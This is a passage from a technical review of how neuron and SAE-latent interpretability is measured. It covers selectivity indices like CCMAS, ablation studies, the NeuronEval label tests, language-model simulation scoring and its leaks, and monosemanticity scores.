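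Other papers use the same name for other variants. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) define one in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*. They take a unit's $N$ top images, find the smallest number of classes $M$ that accounts for a preset share of the activation, and report $(N-M)/(N-1)$. Suppose a unit's top 100 images are equally active and spread evenly over ten classes. Its precision is 0.1, but this index is 0.94 if the preset share is 70%.

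CCMAS is still used. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (2024) applies it unchanged, while *Feature contamination* (2024) compares the top class with the average of all classes, including the top one. With that change, a unit that responds to only one class out of ten scores 0.82 instead of 1.

### Two thirds of a layer, or none of it

Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million photos from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, through the image classifier AlexNet. They kept only the 721,536 that it classified correctly, which probably raises the units' selectivity scores, since it excludes the photos that the network misclassified. They scored a random sample of units from the last three hidden layers: 233 from the convolutional layer conv5, and 2,738 and 2,239 from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7.

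| Criterion | Units in fc7 that meet it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CCMAS above 0.9 | 1,487 | 66% |
| Precision above 0.9 | 14 | 0.6% |
| Localist | 0 | 0% |

No unit in the other two layers was localist either. Unit 255 in fc7, which responds to Monarch butterflies, had the highest recall at perfect precision, at 0.08. Its precision was 0.97 and its CCMAS was 0.9, but the low recall means that at least one photo of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photos did.

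CCMAS is so much higher than precision because it averages over the 999 other classes, so strong responses to a few of them barely lower the score. Suppose a unit responds equally to $k$ classes of equal size, out of 1,000, and to nothing else. With two classes its CCMAS is 0.998, and with 50 it is still 0.91, even though no class would then make up much more than a few percent of the top images. In a data set with only ten classes, a unit that responds equally to two of them scores 0.80. A CCMAS of 0.9 is therefore a much weaker result on ImageNet than on a data set with ten classes, and it is no evidence that a unit responds to only one class.

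Part of the gap between the 14 high-precision units found by Gale and colleagues and the 60% in the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues comes from the categories each study allowed. Zhou's workers could name any theme, including colours, textures and parts of objects, while Gale and colleagues took the largest share of a unit's top 60 images that belonged to one ImageNet class. A unit that responds to dogs of every breed would score close to 1 with a worker who writes "dog", but poorly with ImageNet, which puts different breeds in different classes.

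The measures also give conflicting results on networks newer than AlexNet. Gale and colleagues took the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" in each of three networks. All three units counted as bus detectors under Network Dissection's cutoff, but their precision for buses was 0, 0.27 and 0.53. The first had no buses among its 60 most activating photos. Network Dissection scores units on other images, so both results can be correct, but readers would hardly expect a "bus detector" to have a precision of 0.

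### The Monarch butterfly detector

Unit 1199 in fc6 has a precision of 0.98 and a CCMAS of 0.92. By the 2014 criterion it is a Monarch butterfly detector, but Gale and colleagues argue that this label is misleading because only 59 of the 1,241 Monarch images are among the unit's top 60, a recall of 0.05.

That argument doesn't work, because even a perfect detector would find only 60 of the 1,241 monarchs in its top 60 images, which is also a recall of 0.05. Sixty images are too few to measure recall for a class of this size. The top of the range is still very pure, since monarchs make up 98% of the top 60 but only 0.17% of all the photos, a ratio of about 570.

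The rest of the range provides better evidence against the label. Monarchs turn up at every level of activation, with an average of about 39 and a maximum of 95, and 72 of them (5.8%) don't activate the unit at all. The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82. Since it misses at least 5.8% of Monarchs, at its best threshold it must fire on between 82% and 94% of them and on at most 12% of the other photos. Its firing is therefore a good clue that a photo shows a Monarch, but whether the unit counts as a Monarch detector depends on how many false positives a detector may have.

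### Rare categories produce false alarms

Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above this threshold are false alarms. They report the same for the unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, and at least 96% for every unit. This figure is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus precision. They call it the "false alarm rate", but that term usually means the share of non-members that trigger an alarm, which can't exceed 9% for a unit with an informedness of 0.91.

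Even under that reading, "more than 99%" is slightly too high. In the best case, a unit fires on all 1,241 Monarch photos and 9% of the 720,295 others. Of the 66,068 photos it fires on, 64,827 are then false positives, or 98.1%. The same calculation for unit 1199 gives just under 99%.

A more serious problem is that Monarchs are so rare in this data set that even a fairly good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Three hypothetical units, each detecting 95% of the Monarchs (1,179 of them), illustrate this.

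| Share of other photos that activate the unit | False alarms | Informedness | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72,030 | 0.85 | 98% |
| 1% | 7,203 | 0.94 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 720 | 0.949 | 38% |

The unit in the middle row would look excellent in most settings. If the data held equal numbers of Monarchs and other photos, about 1% of its alarms would be false, rather than 86%. With the actual numbers, even a unit that detects every Monarch would have half its alarms be false if it responded to just 0.17% of the other photos.

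The choice of threshold makes this worse. Informedness gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall, which is 12 Monarchs, and a percentage point of specificity, which is 7,203 other photos. Lowering the threshold therefore raises informedness as long as it adds fewer than 580 other photos for each additional Monarch. When the category is rare, a threshold chosen this way will nearly always produce a very large number of false alarms. The figures of 96% and above therefore reflect the threshold more than the units.

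Recall at perfect precision avoids this threshold, but a single odd photo can sharply lower it. Gale and colleagues therefore also computed recall at 95% precision, which allows one alarm in 20 to be false, and found a similar pattern. This is probably their best evidence, though the test is still strict. To reach full recall, a unit would have to catch all 1,241 Monarchs with at most 65 false alarms among 720,295 photos. That standard is fair for the claim that a unit detects Monarchs among everything ImageNet contains. None of these results rules out the weaker claim that the unit carries a lot of information about Monarchs.

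Gale and colleagues call the meaning of "object detector" a terminological point. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which means recall and precision both above 0.5. A precision-recall curve can show whether a unit meets this standard, but CCMAS and the precision of the top 60 cannot. The 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues included such curves for some of its object detectors, measured on a separate set of annotated scenes, so the criticism that precision ignores recall applies to their 0.75 cutoff but not to everything they published.

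Gale and colleagues suggest that unit 1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If so, low recall for Monarchs shows that "Monarch" is the wrong description of the unit, but another description might still fit it well.

### The same answers give 22% or 4%

People can also judge selectivity directly. For each of 3,299 AlexNet units, Gale and colleagues used a generator network to produce 100 images that strongly activate the unit, and showed the set to five or six people. The raters said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and named it if so. They were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

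| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| fc8 (output) | 71.2% | 59.3% |

Both columns summarise the same answers, so a paper could report either that raters recognised an object in conv5 more than a fifth of the time or that about 11 of its 256 units are interpretable. The second figure is lower because many "yes" answers were for units on which the raters disagreed. Chance alone doesn't explain the interpretable units, because if every conv5 unit had the same 21.7% chance of a "yes" from each rater, fewer than 1% of units would reach 80%.

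The paper gives its cutoff as "at least 80%" of raters in the results but "over 80%" in the methods. With five raters, the first wording requires four of them and the second requires all five.

The output layer is a useful benchmark because training assigns each of its units to one category. Only 59.3% of these units passed, so the test misses about four in ten units that have a known category. The hidden layers' pass rates are still far lower, but it is fairer to compare 4.3% with 59.3% than with 100%.

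The measures differ even on which category a unit prefers. Among conv5 units where the raters agreed on an object, that object matched the class of the most activating photo for 34% of the units and never matched the class picked by CCMAS. For one unit, the raters saw dogs in the images and the most activating photo shows a flat-coated retriever, but CCMAS picked "monitor". In the output layer, both match rates were around 95%.

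### Do networks depend on their selective units?

*Selectivity in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Bristol, lists conflicting claims that highly selective units are harmful, unimportant, or important for only a few classes. The studies behind these claims measured different things, which explains much of the conflict.

Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time by setting their activation to zero, and found that removing units with higher CCMAS did not raise the network's loss more. The rank correlation between CCMAS and the rise in loss was 0.095 in a network that reads handwritten digits and −0.428 in one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, where removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Some of that negative correlation may come from pooling the layers, because selectivity rises with depth while the damage from removal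 falls. But Morcos and colleagues also found a negative correlation within the early layers, and no relationship in the later ones. They concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that methods which study such units "may be misleading".

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, used the same index and the same kind of intervention but measured the largest drop in accuracy for any single class instead of performance over all classes. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Overall accuracy hardly changes because a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points.

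Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective unit does more damage to its worst-hit class. They also reproduced the earlier result that selectivity is a poor guide to the loss of overall accuracy. The largest of 365 per-class drops in accuracy will usually be above zero even for a useless unit, so they used random directions in the same layer as a baseline. Removing a unit did more damage to its worst-hit class than removing a random direction did. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise reports that some units matter to most classes, some to particular ones and some to none.

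The object detectors of 2014 passed a test of precision for any theme a worker could name, whereas CCMAS measures selectivity for the network's output classes. A bed detector helps to recognise bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels, so it has a lower CCMAS than a unit that responds to bedrooms alone. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) found that units important to more scene classes match visual concepts more closely. Ranking units by CCMAS may therefore put some of the most interpretable ones near the bottom. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which also credits units that are informative about several classes. However, they had not measured selectivity for features, and said that their conclusion might not extend to it.

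Leavitt and Morcos argue that removing single units can't settle whether a network needs selective units. Removing one of several copies of an important unit does little, and removal doesn't test whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Their training penalty on the average CCMAS avoids both problems, and reversing its sign rewards selectivity instead. In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, lowering the average from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Accuracy was back to its original level at an average of 0.12 and got worse below about 0.10. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% in the extreme case.

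A penalty on the selectivity of single units might only move that selectivity into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had lowered their selectivity too.

| Study | What changed | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | one unit removed after training | loss over all classes | CCMAS does not predict the damage |
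| Zhou and colleagues | one unit removed after training | largest accuracy drop in any class | higher CCMAS, more damage |
| Leavitt and Morcos | CCMAS raised or lowered during training | accuracy over all classes | less is harmless or helpful up to a point, more is harmful |

These results are compatible, because a network can rely on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if another network, trained differently, recognises them just as well without one. Meta AI (2020), where Leavitt and Morcos did this work, went further and argued that if networks without cat neurons recognise cats equally well, "we shouldn't try to understand DNNs by focusing on cat neurons". This doesn't follow for a network that does have cat neurons, since another network's success without them is little evidence of how this one recognises cats. The penalty also targets selectivity for classes, so a network trained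 under it could have a low average CCMAS and still contain units for fur or wheels, which many classes share.

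## Scoring a written explanation of a unit

Selectivity measures use categories from a fixed list of labels. A written explanation such as "fires on pets" can name any category, so a person or a model has to decide which inputs it fits before anyone can score it.

Scoring an explanation uses two lists with one entry per input. The activation vector $a$ holds the unit's activations, and the concept vector $c$ holds the labels, usually 1 where the explanation fits and 0 where it doesn't. A score is a function $s(a,c)$ of these vectors. Oikarinen and colleagues call this scheme NeuronEval and fit evaluations from 19 studies into it, including several that look very different from each other.

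| Evaluation | Source of the concept vector | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the explanation fits a unit's top images | crowd workers | precision |
| Network Dissection | pixel labels in a data set | IoU |
| A language model reads the explanation and predicts the activations | the model's predictions | correlation |
| An image generator draws new pictures from the explanation | the generator's prompts | AUC, or difference in mean activation |

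Most human studies use the method in the first row because it requires less labeling. Precision depends only on the inputs that activate the unit, so people don't have to label the rest.

NeuronEval leaves out scores that compare an explanation's wording with a "correct" description written by people. Oikarinen and colleagues distrust such scores because a polysemantic unit may have no single correct description.

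### Pets, dogs and animals

Their example is the pet unit introduced at the start, which fires on three of six animal pictures (two dogs and a cat). The table below swaps their names for precision and recall. Its last two columns show two more of their statistics for the same pictures.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | IoU | Accuracy | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
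| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Animal" scores as well as "pet" on precision, and "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet" on recall. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU. It is also the only label with perfect accuracy, the share of pictures on which unit and label agree, but only because pets make up half of this tiny data set. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the label is the same for every picture.

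### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that any statistic can take. The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow:

1. Take a unit and the labels of its correct concept, and compute the score.
2. Delete each positive label with a probability of one half.
3. Compute the score again.
4. Check whether it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale where the statistic runs from 0 to 1.
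5. Repeat for every unit and report the share of units whose score fell.

The extra-labels test imitates an explanation that is too broad. It differs only in step 2, which changes randomly chosen negative labels to positive until the number of positives has about doubled.

They ran both tests on eight sets of units from image and language models, and on simulated ideal units whose activity matches a concept exactly. A statistic passes if the average share is above 90% in every case. These are the averages for the real units:

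| Statistic | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | pass |
| AUPRC, explanation predicts unit | 95.6% | 99.5% | pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | pass |
| AUPRC, unit predicts concept | 99.2% | 95.6% | borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | borderline |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | fail |
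| Balanced accuracy, explanation predicts unit | 98.7% | 53.7% | fail |
| AUC, explanation predicts unit | 95.0% | 59.2% | fail |
| Pearson, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | fail |
| Spearman, top-and-random sample | 80.0% | 59.8% | fail |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | fail |
| Balanced accuracy, unit predicts concept | 64.2% | 99.5% | fail |
| AUC, unit predicts concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | fail |
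| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | fail |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so F1 and IoU rank explanations in the same order. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products $a_ic_i$ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, and Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each vector's mean. AUC is the probability that a random positive input ranks above a random negative one. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) raises a concept's score for appearing in the top inputs and subtracts a penalty for being common elsewhere. Whether WPMI passes or fails depends on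 the size of that penalty.

Recall scores 46% on the missing-labels test because randomly deleting labels raises it about as often as it lowers it. It scores 0% on the ideal units, where deleting labels can't change it.

A pass is based on an average, so it can hide a poor result. In the final layer of a network that classifies scenes, deleting half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of units. The hidden-layer results also favor IoU, because the correct concepts for those units are unknown and Oikarinen and colleagues used the concept with the highest IoU instead.

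Errors in real explanations aren't random, so a repeat of the tests on ImageNet used real subcategories and supercategories, such as "dog" for a breed. The same statistics did well. Some of the others improved, and balanced accuracy with the explanation as predictor went from 0% to 65% on the extra-labels test. That may be because a real supercategory often contains far more than twice as many images as the category within it.

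A statistic that fails a test can still be useful for some claims. For example, high precision is reasonable evidence that a unit doesn't mix unrelated concepts, as long as the explanation isn't so broad that it fits almost anything.

### Most failures come from rare concepts

Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a lizard, and a unit fires on exactly those 10. The explanation "green lizard" fits 5 of them, while "reptile" fits all 10 and 10 other images.

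| Statistic | "green lizard" | "lizard" | "reptile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 1 | 0.9990 |
| AUC, explanation predicts unit | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9995 |
| AUC, unit predicts concept | 0.9997 | 1 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is nearly the same for all three explanations because all three are right about at least 9,980 images that show no reptile and don't activate the unit. Each AUC has the same problem in one direction. IoU, F1 and AUPRC ignore those images, and Pearson correlation gives them very little weight.

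If lizards were common, accuracy would penalize an explanation that is too broad. With 4,000 lizards and an explanation that fits 8,000 images, accuracy would fall from 1 to 0.6. Experiments show a similar pattern. In a data set of birds where every concept appears in at least 5% of images, extra labels lowered the AUC with the explanation as predictor for 91% of units in one model and all units in another. On ImageNet, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images, extra labels lowered it for 30% of units.

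Informedness and CCMAS, two measures of selectivity, can also be nearly perfect even when a label covers only half of what the unit responds to. Informedness is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, with the unit as the predictor, so "green lizard" gets 0.9995. CCMAS gives it 0.999 if the unit's activations are all 0 or 1. This weakness matters most for SAEs, whose latents fire rarely by design.

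### Letting a language model predict the activations

Labels for every token of a large text collection would cost a great deal, so researchers often have a language model supply them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method, known as simulation scoring, at OpenAI. The LessWrong post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* follows the same protocol and spells it out:

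1. GPT-4 sees five text fragments that strongly activate the unit, with the activation of every token, and writes an explanation.
2. A second model sees only the explanation and predicts the activation of every token in ten new fragments.
3. Five of these fragments strongly activate the unit, and five are random.
4. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations over all ten.

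OpenAI's summary of the work, published under the same title, reports that the vast majority of explanations for GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, meaning that, by GPT-4's scoring, each accounts for most of its neuron's "top-activating behavior".

The mixture in step 3 is called top-and-random sampling. It solves a real problem, because a rare unit would probably be silent on all ten fragments if they were random, and the correlation would be undefined. But it rarely catches an explanation that is too broad. If the explanation wrongly covers a share $f$ of all inputs, the chance that $m$ random inputs include at least one of these errors is

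$$1-(1-f)^m$$

Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 random inputs. If a concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, a broad explanation that labels twice as many inputs is wrong on another 0.1%. A sample of 25 has a 2.5% chance of including one of these errors, and a sample of five random fragments has a 0.5% chance. In their simulation with ideal units, doubling the labels lowered the score in 2.7% of cases. In the other cases, the broad explanation and the correct one get the same or nearly the same score.

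The people who built these methods noticed early that explanations were "overly broad", a discovery that Bills and colleagues credit to Leo Gao in their contribution notes. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, makes the same criticism of simulation scoring and calls random counterexamples a weak signal.

NeuronEval also classifies the scores of Bricken and colleagues as top-and-random sampling, which isn't quite fair. Their model, Claude, predicted activations for 60 short passages per latent. Thirty came from across the latent's activation range, ten were random, and twenty contained the latent's top tokens in other contexts. For a latent that fires on "the" in texts about machine learning, these twenty would contain "the" in other kinds of text. Such passages can expose an explanation that leaves out the context, but not one that adds unrelated words.

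A correlation over all tokens also rewards a predictor for telling the top fragments from the random ones, even if it can't tell which tokens matter. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the two abilities:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

The first correlation is within fragments and the second is between fragment averages. $B$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between fragments, and $\hat B$ is the same for the predictions. A predictor that gives every token its fragment's true average scores exactly $\sqrt B$. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, this predictor scored 0.288 on average, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. No real predictor has access to the true averages, but OpenAI's files list the top fragments first, and a rule that used only this order scored 0.227.

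Other automated scores have similar leaks. In fuzzing, a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen found that the genuine examples usually had fewer marks than the decoys. Without using the explanation, a rule based on the decoys' number of marks was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over genuine examples and decoys), compared with 83.8% for the language models. Published rankings may still be right, since a leak that raises every score need not change their order. On passages without these cues, one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true activations when it was given the unit's own explanation, and 0.01 when it was given another unit's.

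### Explanations that score 0.8 and fit half the time

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's best explanations, drawn at random from those that scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activate the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether they fit the explanation.

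The mean F1 was 0.56. Recall was 0.64, so about a third of the words that should have activated the neuron didn't. Precision was 0.50, so half of what activated the neuron didn't fit the explanation. (Huang and colleagues swap the two names, as NeuronEval does.) A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and also fired on one about the Declaration of Independence.

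The evaluation counted any activation above zero, however faint, while OpenAI's claim was about top activations. This difference explains little of the gap, because fitting a threshold for each neuron raised F1 only to 0.60.

Top-and-random sampling explains more of the low recall. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about one of the two years, but it will score perfectly unless "2001" appears in one of five random excerpts. Top-and-random sampling is biased towards precision, so it doesn't account for the low precision. The most likely cause of that is that the top excerpts leave out the weaker activations, where other meanings tend to appear.

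Among 300 explanations that all received an OpenAI score between 0.8 and 1, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with that score. OpenAI's score is therefore no help in choosing among the best explanations. But because the range is so narrow, the correlation is weak evidence about whether an explanation with a score of 0.8 is better than one with 0.2.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what the explanations suggest. In one task, the model completed "The year after 2023 is" while they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year. They found no evidence that the neurons carry the concepts described in the explanations.

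### Units whose function is known

Each unit in a classifier's final layer has a known category, so these units allow a direct check on the statistics. Oikarinen and colleagues paired every such unit with every candidate explanation and scored all the pairs. They then computed the AUPRC over pairs, which is 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one and close to 0 for random guessing. They averaged it over ten settings, a few of which used other units with known concepts.

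| Statistic | Average of ten settings | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | The same with 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC, explanation predicts unit | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Pearson, top-and-random sample | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
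| Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The last two columns show how much the result depends on which wrong explanations are among the candidates. When all the candidates are ImageNet classes, which don't overlap, nearly every statistic gets a perfect result. When "dog" is a candidate for a unit that detects one breed, precision doesn't distinguish the two explanations, and its result drops from 1.00 to 0.08. A researcher who tests a scoring method only on classes that don't overlap would miss this failure.

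The average separates the other statistics less clearly. Recall fails the missing-labels test, yet its average is within 0.01 of those for F1 and IoU, which pass both tests.

Spearman's terrible result is probably an artefact. Spearman correlation replaces values with their ranks, and in a concept vector nearly all values are tied at zero. The usual practice is to give tied values their average rank. If no two activations are equal and a share $\gamma$ of inputs contains the concept, this gives

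$$\rho = (2\,\text{AUC}-1)\sqrt{3\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

with the unit as predictor in the AUC. ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so Spearman should rank the pairs almost exactly as this AUC does. The AUC scored 0.94 in that setting and Spearman 0.002. The ideal units point the same way. Their vectors contain only zeros and ones, for which Spearman with average ranks equals Pearson, but Pearson passed there and Spearman failed. The paper doesn't say how it ranked ties, and some arbitrary order would explain both results. The 0.09 is therefore weak evidence against papers that use Spearman, including that of Bricken and colleagues. The formula does reveal a different drawback: for a concept found in 0.1% of inputs, even a perfect detector can't score above 0.05, so scores for rare and common concepts aren't comparable.

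Cosine similarity depends on the unit's average activation, even though the next layer's bias can cancel any shift in that average. Neither of the label tests detects this flaw. Adding 1 to every activation of the pet unit gives [2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1]. The cosine is then 0.89 for "pet" and 0.95 for "animal", so the wrong explanation scores higher. When Oikarinen and colleagues did the same to the concept units of a bird classifier, cosine's result fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other statistics' results did not change. They recommend Pearson correlation instead.

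They also warn that final-layer units may differ systematically from hidden units, the subject of most explanations. Every statistic here concerns only what activates a unit. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

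### Correcting a biased sample

It is possible to oversample the top inputs and then undo the bias by giving them less weight. Bricken and colleagues tried this. Their latents fire on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, so the ten random passages ended up with almost all the weight, and the latents were nearly always silent there. Many scores fell close to zero. An explanation could do well by predicting zero almost everywhere, and even a few false positives were very costly, so the corrected score favoured explanations that were too narrow. They kept the uncorrected score for their main results. (On that score, latents from a network with shuffled weights had a higher median than those from the trained one.)

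Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, got better results by choosing the sample differently. A cheap image model first guesses which images contain the concept. They then draw images with a probability roughly proportional to

$$\left|\frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\cdot\frac{\hat c_i-\mu_{\hat c}}{\sigma_{\hat c}}\right|$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the guess for image $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are means and standard deviations. This is the size of the image's estimated contribution to the Pearson correlation. Human raters label the chosen images, and each image's weight is its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability. The method also favours images that probably contain the concept but don't activate the unit, which top-and-random sampling nearly always misses. It needed about a thirtieth as many labels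 as uniform sampling for the same error.

Rater mistakes are the other obstacle, since crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If one worker labelled the 10,000 images, ten of which show lizards, the worker would label about 1,300 images "lizard" by mistake and nine correctly. Using Bayes' rule to combine several ratings with the image model's guess cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five. Together, the two changes reduced the cost of scoring one explanation from about $600 to about $4, so cost is now a much weaker reason for rating only the top images.

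## Scoring whether a unit responds to one concept

A unit can have a very good explanation and still respond to several concepts. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a latent that responds to five unrelated concepts can get the same explanation score as a latent that responds to one, if the explanation lists all five. Researchers have therefore proposed scores for monosemanticity itself, which rest on quite different assumptions.

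| Score | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | how similar a unit's activating images are in another network's embedding | images of one concept have similar embeddings |
| Tversky score | how many other latents a latent's activating images have in common | one concept comes with a consistent context |
| DAME | how well a short explanation lets a language model rank texts by activation | a short explanation has room for only one concept |
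| One-to-five rating | how consistent a latent's top texts look to a language model | the top texts represent the rest |

### Similar images as a sign of one concept

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score for image networks. It requires an encoder, a second network that turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The calculation has four steps:

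1. Compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
2. Rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the results $\tilde a_n$.
3. Give each pair of images the weight $\tilde a_n\tilde a_m$.
4. Take the weighted average of the similarities:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

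The paper gives the number of pairs as the denominator, presumably by mistake. With that denominator, a latent that fires on only a few of 50,000 images would score almost zero, but the paper reports latents with scores of 1.00.

The score needs no labels, and it uses every image, so nobody has to choose how many top images to look at. To check it against human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed online workers the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority of three workers chose the higher-scoring unit in 56% of cases when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and in 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8 (an appendix table gives 100%). This is good evidence that the score measures visual similarity, which the workers were asked to judge. It is weaker evidence that the score measures monosemanticity, because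 unrelated things can look alike and a single concept can take many forms.

Suppose unit P fires on two photos of oranges and, half as strongly, on two photos of basketballs. Unit Q fires on a piano, a flute, a drum and a harp, and on nothing but musical instruments. These are P's pairs, with made-up similarities:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Weight of each | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| two oranges | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
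| an orange and a basketball | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| two basketballs | 1 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The weighted similarities add up to 2.325 and the weights to 3.25, so P scores 0.72. If every pair of instruments has a similarity of 0.3, Q scores 0.30 whatever its activations are. P then gets more than twice Q's score, even though P has two meanings and Q has one.

The paper mainly compares neurons with latents. In the last layer of the image model CLIP, neurons score 0.01 on average, while the latents of one SAE with four times as many units average 0.23. Part of that gap probably comes from step 2. A latent has zero activation on most images, so those images get a weight of zero. A neuron in this layer can be negative or positive, so rescaling puts its average activation near 0.5, and nearly every image gets a substantial weight. The neuron's score is then close to the average similarity of all images,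 however coherent its top images are. This would explain why the neurons' scores have a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Setting each neuron's below-average activations to zero before rescaling would make the comparison fairer.

Whether a paper reports the best latent's score or the average also affects how interpretable an SAE appears. When Pach and colleagues widened an SAE on this layer from 768 latents to 49,152, the highest score rose from 0.82 to 1.00, but the average fell from 0.16 to 0.13. The maximum of 49,152 scores tends to be higher than the maximum of 768 even if the latents are no better. A latent can also easily get a perfect score by accident. If it fires on only two images, its score is the similarity between them, so two near-identical photos are enough for 1.00.

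### Encoders that give all images similar embeddings

Some encoders place all their embeddings in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, measured the average similarity between images in three encoders and got 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3. The latents' MonoSemanticity scores were also highest for CLIP, followed by BLIP2 and then DINOv3.

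A simple model shows why. Suppose a share $b$ of every embedding's squared length lies along one common direction. If $s$ is the similarity of what remains, the similarity of the full embeddings is

$$b + (1-b)\,s$$

With $b=0.5$, P's score rises from 0.72 to 0.86 and Q's from 0.30 to 0.65. A unit that fires on random images has an average $s$ of 0 and now scores 0.50.

The choice of encoder can change whether a neuron counts as monosemantic. Pach and colleagues scored the same CLIP neurons with two encoders, and the average score was 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. At a cutoff of 0.4, all of these neurons would count as monosemantic with the CLIP encoder and none would with DINOv2.

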